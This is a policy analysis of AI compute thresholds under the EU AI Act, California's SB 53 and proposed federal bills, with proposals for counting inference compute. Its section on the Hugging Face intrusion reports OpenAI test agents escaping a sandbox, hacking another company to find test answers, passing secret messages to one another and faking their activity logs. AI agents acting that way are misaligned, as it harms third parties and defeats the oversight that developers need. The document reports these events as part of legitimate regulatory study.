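The Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that contain them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

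The AI Act has no separate legal category for AI agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent must at least be able to process input from its environment and take actions that may affect that environment. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA, explains that agents can qualify as AI systems because they typically combine a general-purpose model with an interface. In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026). At the time, the AI Office was still assessing the new risks from agents.

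When OpenAI uses its own model in Codex, it has the duties that apply to the model and any that apply to the system. If another company builds an agent on the same model, OpenAI remains the model's provider and the other company may become the system's provider. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that OpenAI's compliance work on the model does not cover the other company's agent. The builder therefore needs enough information from OpenAI to test the whole system. Model developers normally have to give builders documentation, but the Act exempts some free and open-source models unless they have systemic risk.

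The agent builder's duties depend mainly on what the agent is for. An agent that screens job applicants could fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, which has its own safety requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed many of these requirements to 2027 and 2028. An agent that writes software would usually fall outside the category, however capable it is. Its builder might still have to tell users they are dealing with an AI.

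The Act thus has no systemic-risk category for systems. If a scaffold turned a middling model into a dangerous hacking agent, the scaffold's builder would not become subject to the model rules. The Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk, but the duties would then fall on the model's developer, which might have had nothing to do with the scaffold.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the existing framework already addresses, in principle, the risks that tool use and multi-step planning amplify, although those risks still need dedicated analysis. This fairly describes the duties on developers of systemic-risk models, but it is less convincing for a scaffold built around a model below the threshold.

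In one case, a scaffold builder can become responsible for a model without training anything. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids distribution and use of its model there, but another company builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the company would presumably take on the systemic-risk duties too.

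### Testing under the Code of Practice

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them behave dangerously. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act leaves most of the details of how to do this to a Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but a developer that does not follow it must show that its own approach is adequate.

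The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of systemic-risk models, not to makers of AI systems. But it extends the developer's risk assessment beyond the model's weights. The assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture, other software that might incorporate the model, and "the computing resources available at inference".

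An appendix on evaluations covers elicitation, or drawing out the most a model can do. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise the chance of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. These methods must match both the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. Signatories can do this by adjusting inference compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

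To match potential misusers, a developer would need to run a much larger test than a normal chat session. A criminal group could afford thousands of hacking attempts at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, at about $10 each. A developer that gave its model one attempt with 2.5 million tokens would therefore struggle to claim that its test matched such a group.

The code doesn't set a token budget, a number of attempts or a list of scaffolds. This lets the standard rise as methods improve, but it also leaves room for developers and the Commission to disagree about what is enough. The Future of Life Institute's review of models from eight companies notes flexible token limits in some hacking tests, and results from tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that count a success if any of five attempts succeeds. Five attempts are few compared with the number Brown and colleagues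 used, though they may be enough for laboratory questions whose answers someone misusing the model can't quickly check.

Even careful testers can choose the wrong scaffold, as HAL's team did with Opus 4.5. The Act partly allows for this by requiring developers to keep assessing and reducing systemic risk throughout the model's life. If someone released a much better scaffold after launch, the developer would have reason to test the model again. SB 53 doesn't expressly require retesting in that case.

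The Act therefore does not count inference at deployment toward its compute trigger, but the duties that follow do cover it. If DeepSeek's full training total for V4-Pro were 9.9 × 10^24 operations, the company would have no duty to test the model with large inference budgets and strong scaffolds. At 1.01 × 10^25 operations, it would have that duty unless it rebutted the presumption, even though the model could be equally dangerous in both cases.

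This arrangement also makes designation a weaker remedy. The best evidence for designating a model below the threshold would come from thorough tests with tools and large inference budgets, but developers of such models don't have to run those tests. Unless a developer volunteers its results, the Commission has to rely on its own tests or work by outside researchers such as AISI.

### What the Commission has done so far

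The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025. In August 2026 it gained powers to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect.

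As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model based on its capabilities or changed the 10^25 threshold. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to dangerous models, now has a chair and a vice-chair. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including figures for compute use.

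The Commission has published six reports on how to classify AI models, written by experts whom its science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), assembled. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose adjusting the compute threshold through regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. Vanschoren (2025) discusses safety tests in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. These external studies do not bind the Commission.

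The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. It can also add benchmarks and indicators to keep up with technical progress. In principle, it could bring inference into the test for high-impact capabilities by specifying a benchmark together with the scaffold and token budget to use.

So far, much of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned in a statement collected in *AI Act Documents* that the 10^25 threshold might soon be out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory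 threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to updating it.

A higher threshold would suit the Act's focus on the most advanced models, but it would make designation more important. With a threshold of 10^26, a developer could train a model with ten times the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro and still avoid the presumption. The Commission would have to find the dangerous models among a much larger group whose developers had no duty to test them for systemic risk.

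## The Hugging Face intrusion and the proposal to lower the line

In July 2026, half a year after SB 53 took effect, Hugging Face disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. The company runs a popular site where developers share AI models and datasets. The attacker turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Anthropic has since proposed a federal law with a lower compute threshold, but a lower threshold alone would probably not have made the intrusion reportable.

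### What happened

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a public broadcaster's report from that month, relies mainly on OpenAI's account. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure their full hacking ability. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with almost no internet access. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to look for them.

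Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later investigated the intrusion. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they found agents inside OpenAI's systems had left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. The investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier, in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

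The agents had tools, shared information and worked on one goal in parallel, none of which adds to a model's training compute. Their inference could also have used far less compute than a training run. If each of the 1,200 agents had used 50 million tokens, at V4-Pro's rate of 10^11 operations per token, they would have used 6 × 10^21 operations in total, less than 0.01% of California's threshold. How much the agents gained from their numbers is unknown, because measuring it would require comparing them with a single agent attempting the same attack.

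### Why California did not require a report

Developers send their incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every hack or breach at an AI company. Neither statement mentions training compute, and Snow appears to have used "threshold" to mean the law's definition of a reportable incident.

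SB 53 calls such an event a "critical safety incident". ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the definition, which has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
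- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

The intrusion could therefore have fallen outside the law because it did too little harm, because it began in a test, or because the models were trained with too little compute.

The clearest reason is that the known harm was too small. San Francisco Public Press had summarised the final bill's approach to hacking as "no harm, no need to report". Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the first and third categories. The second covers models that evade their developer's control, but only on the scale of a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

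**Testing** is a weaker reason than some coverage suggested. The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the fourth category and covers those designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, though KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law also provides for some incidents that happen before release. A section reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the reporting system to record whether an incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model".

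The fourth category therefore provides the best argument that OpenAI should have reported the incident, since it requires no injury and the agents had faked their logs. The state could reply that this behaviour did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, or that evasion is to be expected in a hacking test without filters. METR and Redwood Research published their report in late August, after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs. The later statement from the Office of Emergency Services doesn't address them either.

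OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or the unreleased model. If neither was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the incident was not reportable under any of the four categories, regardless of how much harm it did.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. If she meant the compute threshold, her claim conflicts with outside estimates. A month after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that analysts thought a few models had exceeded that threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI is therefore probably a frontier developer, but that doesn't make every model it tests a frontier model.

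The state's decision therefore seems to rest mainly on harm, and possibly also on the testing exclusion. Even removing the compute threshold would leave both obstacles in place.

### What OpenAI, Wiener and the state proposed

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the intrusion, it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. These would include behaviour that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

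The proposal would fix the problems of harm and testing for incidents like this one, because its wording requires no injury. But it still refers to frontier models, so unless the legislature also changed that definition, the same behaviour by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would remain outside the law.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but didn't regard the work as finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right that the incident was harmful enough to qualify, since SB 1047 defined a safety incident as an event that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. It is less certain that the models met the bill's compute threshold. SB 1047 also started from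 10^26 operations and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, so it might have missed the same models.

California's Government Operations Agency published its report on stronger safety laws in November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments as a reason for the recommendations. The report recommends independent testing, emergency shutdowns, wider incident reporting and verified plans for containing models. It also proposes a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

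These recommendations directly address the gaps in harm and testing. The governor's summary leaves the compute threshold unchanged, although baseline standards for every AI company could make the threshold less important. The Carnegie Endowment guide by Ziosi and others also says California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If the legislature followed this advice but kept the current definition of a frontier model, the state would learn more about only the largest models.

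### Claude models below 10^26

The rest may include many of the strongest models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. He credited much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms.

Most of the year's new Claude models are therefore not frontier models under SB 53. If one of them escaped Anthropic's control and someone died as a result, the law would not require the company to report it. Anthropic would still have duties for any Claude model above the threshold.

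McCandlish's statement is strong evidence for Hooker's objection that a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning as training methods improve. Anthropic's models are among the leaders, whereas the best earlier examples of capable models below a threshold came from DeepSeek, whose models were usually some way behind.

The statement is much weaker evidence about inference and scaffolds. A better training algorithm improves the weights, so the model does better even with the same token budget and scaffold. McCandlish did not say how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning or better tools, and researchers can't work this out from his figures for training compute. They would have to run older and newer models with the same token budget and scaffold, then change the budget and the scaffold one at a time.

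The causes also overlap. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use a long chain of thought or recover from a failed command, which makes later inference more useful. This fits AISI's finding that newer models benefit more from very large token budgets. Some of what McCandlish credits to algorithms may therefore appear only when a user runs more inference, but his statement gives no way to estimate how much.

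### Anthropic's proposal and the objection from start-ups

Anthropic has responded by proposing a lower threshold for large developers. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

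David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He argued that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he objected that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect the large ones from competition.

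The proposal applies only to large developers, so a start-up would not be covered just because it trained one model with 2 × 10^25 operations. This answers the most direct version of the objection. It also distinguishes the proposal from the EU AI Act, whose presumption at 10^25 operations applies to companies of any size.

However, keeping small companies out of scope depends almost entirely on the size test, because the cost of compute no longer excludes them. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. On that trend, a run of 10^25 operations, which they priced at $7 million in 2024, would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026, which many start-ups can afford.

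Sacks's word "eventually" matters because successful start-ups would grow into a size test that used a fixed amount of revenue. Legislators can set that amount high, as they did in California, where amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford a safety team, so Sacks's concern about fixed costs is weak against a test at that level, though it would be much stronger against a low or vague one.

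His comparison with 10^27 is also less persuasive after McCandlish's disclosure. Other companies may train at that scale, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth as much compute. A threshold meant to cover the strongest models has to be low enough to include them.

A better reason for caution is Heim and Koessler's argument that, all else being equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold, because compute is a crude way to identify dangerous models. A threshold of 10^25 suits duties such as notifying the government and testing the model, but it is harder to defend as the only basis for blocking a release. The Next Web's account of the leaked draft suggests that Anthropic's bill partly reflects this distinction, since the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it.

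A lower threshold would also change which companies have duties. It would cover a large laboratory that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sold it with very long reasoning, whereas SB 53 leaves that laboratory out. V4-Pro would be a borderline case, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and R1 would remain well below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment had already used DeepSeek to show that models under California's threshold can carry risks. US government tests had found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than comparable ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

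### A tenfold safety margin

Neither version of the threshold counts inference at deployment, but a lower one can allow for it indirectly by covering models that could become dangerous with longer reasoning and better software. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended taking improvements made after pretraining into account when choosing the threshold, instead of trying to add them to the compute count. They cited estimates that these improvements can raise a model's capability as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would.

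Suppose lawmakers want to cover any model that could match the abilities of an unimproved model trained with 10^26 operations. If later improvements are worth a factor of g, the threshold should be:

threshold = 10^26 / g

Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten gives 10^25, Anthropic's number, which falls inside Heim and Koessler's range. But better training algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they halve it every nine months, it has fallen by a factor of about three in the 14 months since Newsom signed SB 53. The table shows the threshold with and without an adjustment for better algorithms.

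| Value of later improvements, in training compute | Threshold needed, same training algorithms | Threshold needed to match a 10^26 model from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 20 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |

Once better algorithms are included, 10^25 is too high in every row, because it leaves about a threefold margin for inference and scaffolds, which is less than the low end of Heim and Koessler's range. The calculation assumes that lawmakers care about the abilities a 10^26 model had in 2025, and nobody has shown that danger begins at that level. If it begins at a higher level of ability, the margin is larger.

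The amount of extra inference compute that a tenfold margin can cover depends heavily on the task. On short programming problems, the scaffold LATS would have used up the whole margin with at most 80 times the compute of a single answer. A token budget more than 600 times larger on HealthBench would have used almost none of it.

AISI's results allow a rough estimate for hacking. Raising the token budget 20-fold, to 50 million, lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold. With the smaller budget, AISI had found that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would have taken about 13 months.

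Converting those months into training compute requires a guess about what drove the progress. If only algorithms improved, halving the compute needed every nine months, 13 months are worth a factor of about three. If developers also increased training compute fourfold each year, the long-run growth rate that Heim and Koessler report, the factor is about 13. On hacking tasks, then, the 20-fold increase in tokens could use up anything from a third of a tenfold margin to slightly more than all of it. (McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the lower figure may be closer for recent Claude models.)

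An attacker could use more than 50 million tokens, which cost only about $10 per attempt in AISI's tests. Hundreds of agents could also attempt the same intrusion, as they did at Hugging Face, and share what they found. Lawmakers could lower the threshold further, but a threshold of 10^24 would cover many more ordinary models. It would also become less useful over time, because at the nine-month rate, better algorithms alone reduce the training compute needed for a given capability tenfold in two and a half years.

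A fixed threshold in a federal statute could become outdated before Congress changes it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that California can amend its law fairly easily, while Congress may need years even when most members agree on a change. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers. The agency could then lower the threshold as algorithms improve and widen the margin as tests show larger gains from inference.

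## Proposals to count inference compute in the definition

A lower training-compute threshold leaves a margin for capability gains from inference but does not measure them. Other proposals would count inference compute in the legal definition, though no such rule is in force. Ansari surveyed the existing compute thresholds in September 2026 and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

To compare the proposals, suppose a developer trains a model with just over 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. Under the widely used Chinchilla scaling rule, training compute is best spent with about 20 training tokens per parameter, which here means about 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. Each token the finished model reads or writes takes about 1.8 × 10^11 operations.

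### Inference above the normal level

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, start from this "compute-optimal" balance. In a balanced model, the compute per token grows roughly with the square root of training compute. They treat that level of inference as normal and ask how much training compute anything above it replaces:

adjusted compute = training compute × factor of training saved by the extra inference

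A model would cross the legal threshold if its adjusted compute did. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving separately for two groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Inference per request, compared with normal | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Maths and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Their own worked example is a model trained with 10^24 operations. They put its normal inference at about 10^11 operations and suppose that the developer uses 10^15 instead. They value the excess at 100 times the training compute, so the model counts as 10^26 and passes the European threshold. (They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

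The baseline is a bigger problem. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, but their baseline of 10^11 operations is roughly what this model needs for one token. A plain answer of 500 tokens takes about 9 × 10^13 operations, or 900 times the baseline. Read literally, the rule would put almost any model of this size over the European threshold as soon as it answered a question. The rule works better if the baseline is a typical complete answer. If that is 500 tokens, the model counts as 10^26 only when a request uses 500,000 tokens, a thousandfold increase.

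The baseline also depends on how the developer divides its training compute between parameters and data. The developer could use the same 10^24 operations to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. This model could attempt a question nine times with the compute that the 90-billion-parameter model uses for one attempt, and all nine attempts would count as normal use under the rule.

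Developers already favor small models because they are cheaper to run. MIRI estimates that models' active parameters are shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the Chinchilla optimum. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, about a sixth of the optimum for its pretraining compute.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, calculate how a developer should train a model if it knows in advance how many attempts users will make. They look for the best performance within two limits:

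6 × parameters × training tokens ≤ training budget

2 × parameters × attempts ≤ inference budget per token

An inference budget of 140 billion operations per token allows one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters, or seven by a model with 10 billion. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that the best design is a much smaller model trained on far more data than Chinchilla recommends. All 106 models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models. If it does, a developer could design a model for heavy sampling from the start, and a baseline that assumes Chinchilla's proportions would miss part of the extra inference.

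### A second, lower threshold

Ord suggests that the law cover every model with more than 10^26 operations of pretraining, as well as models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers gave them further training that enables heavy use of inference. This rule does not measure inference, so it would treat the example model the same whether a customer used 500 tokens or 50 million. The law would cover that model only if its developer had trained it to reason at length.

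Some evidence suggests that reasoning training is what lets a model benefit from much more inference compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model it was probably built from. Reasoning training improved the results slightly at the same answer length. It also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which accounted for most of the improvement. Ord estimates that such training added only around 1% to the total training compute of the first reasoning models, so including it in a cumulative count would barely change the total.

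The second threshold would cover DeepSeek's R1, V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro, which are all below 10^25 on the available estimates. But reasoning has become a standard feature of new models, so the extra condition would exclude fewer and fewer of them, and the rule would become close to a plain 10^24 threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with a model above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 with one above 10^24, though both numbers must be higher now.

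The condition would also miss some models that benefit from extra inference. Brown and colleagues got large gains from repeated sampling with models that came out before o1 and had no comparable reasoning training. A 10^24 FLOP model without such training could make 10,000 attempts at a programming problem and remain outside the law. Ord acknowledges that a second threshold also makes the rule more complex and its boundary less clear.

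### A weighted sum of logarithms

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose replacing training compute with a combined score:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

With base-ten logarithms, each term counts orders of magnitude, so training compute of 10^24 contributes 24 × a. The weights a and b determine how much each kind of compute matters. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues offer the formula as a rough approximation of capability. They don't set the weights or a threshold, or specify whether inference compute means the amount used for one task or for all use of the model. A regulator would have to decide these things before using the formula for classification.

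A rule of thumb in Ord's earlier paper supplies one possible set of weights:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

This is the weighted sum with a = 1 and b = 0.7, if inference is measured relative to a normal amount. If the regulator entered the raw number of operations instead, a 500-token answer would add almost 10 to the score, and even tiny models would pass 26. If a 500-token answer counts as zero, 500,000 tokens add 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so the example model scores 26.1, equivalent to training with about 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

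The table applies the three designs to the example model, using the 500-token baseline. The first and last designs give an adjusted amount of training compute to compare with the legal threshold.

| Tokens used on one task | Inference above normal | Second, lower threshold | Weighted sum, b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10^24 | Covered if trained to reason at length | 10^24 |
| 500,000 | 10^26 | Same | 1.3 × 10^26 |
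| 50 million | 10^26 on most tasks, 10^27 on maths and coding | Same | 3 × 10^27 |

The weighted sum has no upper limit, so at this weight even a model trained with 10^20 operations would reach the Californian threshold if someone gave it about 400 million times the normal inference. Models stop improving long before that, and the Pythia models in Brown and colleagues' tests gained nothing on programming problems. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models and found that scores on the easier maths benchmarks levelled off below 10^16 operations. Extra inference could not make up for a model's limitations on problems too complex for it.

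One of the formulas from Roberts and colleagues can represent such a limit:

predicted error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. Researchers estimate the other values from experiments. More attempts shrink only the last term, so a model's size and training data set a minimum that further attempts cannot lower. A regulator could use a formula like this, but would need new estimates for each kind of task.

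### How much training a unit of inference replaces

The first and last designs require an exchange rate between inference and training compute, and choosing a second threshold implies one. The last column of the table below gives the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that one order of magnitude of inference compute replaces. This number is b in the weighted sum.

| Estimate | Increase in inference | Equivalent increase in training | Rate |
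|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), rule of thumb | Somewhat more than 10 times | 10 times | Just under 1 |
| The same research as Ord reports it | 10 times | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | 0.7 to 1 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, maths and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 0.5 to 0.8 |
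| Ord's example | 10,000 times | 1,000 times | 0.75 |
| MIRI (2026) | 14 times, in tokens | 10 times | 0.9 |

The differences between these rates can decide whether a law applies. If the example model uses 1,000 times its normal inference, a rate of 0.5 makes it equivalent to one trained with about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold, while a rate of 1 makes it equivalent to one trained with 10^27, which is ten times the threshold.

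The agreement is also weaker than it seems, because the first five rows are not independent. Pistillo and Villalobos take their ranges from Villalobos and Atkinson, and Ord cites the same report along with a 2021 study of board games. Ord's example of a 10^24 model performing like a 10^27 model illustrates what such rates imply. The range of 3 to 10 times would put the result between 10^26 and 10^28, and the 0.7 rule gives about 6 × 10^26.

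Ord's example also assumes that inference compute can keep replacing training compute through a 10,000-fold increase in inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates of how far each technique can go. Repeated sampling can replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute with six of inference, but only if answers are easy to check. If checking is hard, the limit is about one order of magnitude of training for one and a half of inference, so a 10,000-fold increase is far beyond the useful range. MIRI also doubts Ord's example because of the plateaus in its own data.

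Most of the data behind these proposals predate the reasoning models that made this issue urgent. Villalobos and Atkinson published in July 2023, more than a year before o1, and gave no figure for chain of thought. The data in Pistillo and Villalobos's charts come from a 2022 code-writing model and Brown and colleagues' 2024 experiments with repeated sampling.

Newer estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that, on maths and science questions, early reasoning models performed like ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. Its estimates ranged from no gain to 100 times. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If that split is on a logarithmic scale, longer thinking was equivalent to about tripling training compute and took 10 to 20 times as many tokens. That is a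 rate of 0.4 to 0.5 orders of magnitude of training compute per order of magnitude of tokens. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from its predecessor only in its added reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

The most recent estimate, from MIRI in August 2026, rests mainly on one benchmark of hard science questions, GPQA Diamond. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that larger models reached with 111,300. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but its token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

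Token counts are also a poor substitute for operation counts, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both groups of models had Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to training data, the smaller ones would use about a third as much compute per token. The 14-fold difference in tokens would then be a less than fivefold difference in operations, making inference a considerably better substitute for training than MIRI's figure suggests. A law that counts operations therefore can't use a rate measured in tokens without converting it.

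AISI's hacking tests are closer to the harms the laws address. In those tests, using 20 times as many tokens helped about as much as using 3 to 13 times the training compute, depending on what drove recent progress. Each tenfold increase in inference compute was therefore worth about 0.4 to 0.9 orders of magnitude of training compute. Nobody appears to have measured this rate directly for agents working on long tasks.

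Training compute may also need more than one rate. Current laws count pretraining and reinforcement learning equally. In the paper on reinforcement learning, Ord estimates that using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves results only as much as using three times as much for inference. Ord also estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord based these estimates on a few points on OpenAI's charts, and that better algorithms have probably improved the returns since then.

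### One task or all use

A law that counts inference also has to define the period or activity it counts. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters powers a translation service that processes a trillion tokens a day. The model uses 2 × 10^22 operations a day, so its total reaches 10^25 after 500 days, even though it translates no better than it did on the first day.

Suppose someone has a model with 100 billion active parameters use a billion tokens on one difficult task, such as breaking into a defended network. The attempt takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, a fifty-thousandth of what the translation service used. A threshold of 10^25 operations on total inference would therefore cover the translation service but not the attack.

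The logarithms in the weighted sum don't solve this problem. If the inference term counted total use, with Ord's weight of 0.7, the translation model's score would rise by 1.9 between the first day and the 500th. That is equivalent to multiplying its training compute by almost 80, even though the model's capabilities would be unchanged.

Most inference compute at a large company goes to serving more people. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* describes the simplest case, in which a developer doubles its inference compute, runs twice as many copies of the model and gets twice as much output. A large total of inference compute can still matter because a fault in a widely used model affects many people, but the EU AI Act already has a more direct measure of reach, the number of registered business users.

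Pistillo and Villalobos avoid the problem of totals by counting each request separately, but a request can be too small a unit. A customer who sends 1,000 requests of 500 tokens about the same problem uses as much compute as one who sends a single request of 500,000 tokens. Under their rule, the long request could push the example model over the European threshold, while each short one would count as normal. Agents usually make many short calls, so their requests would typically count as normal too.

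The unit therefore has to be the whole task, including every attempt and every call. But tasks have no obvious boundary. Counting the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents as one task instead of 700 makes the compute per task about 700 times larger, a bigger difference than the gap between the example model and the Californian threshold.

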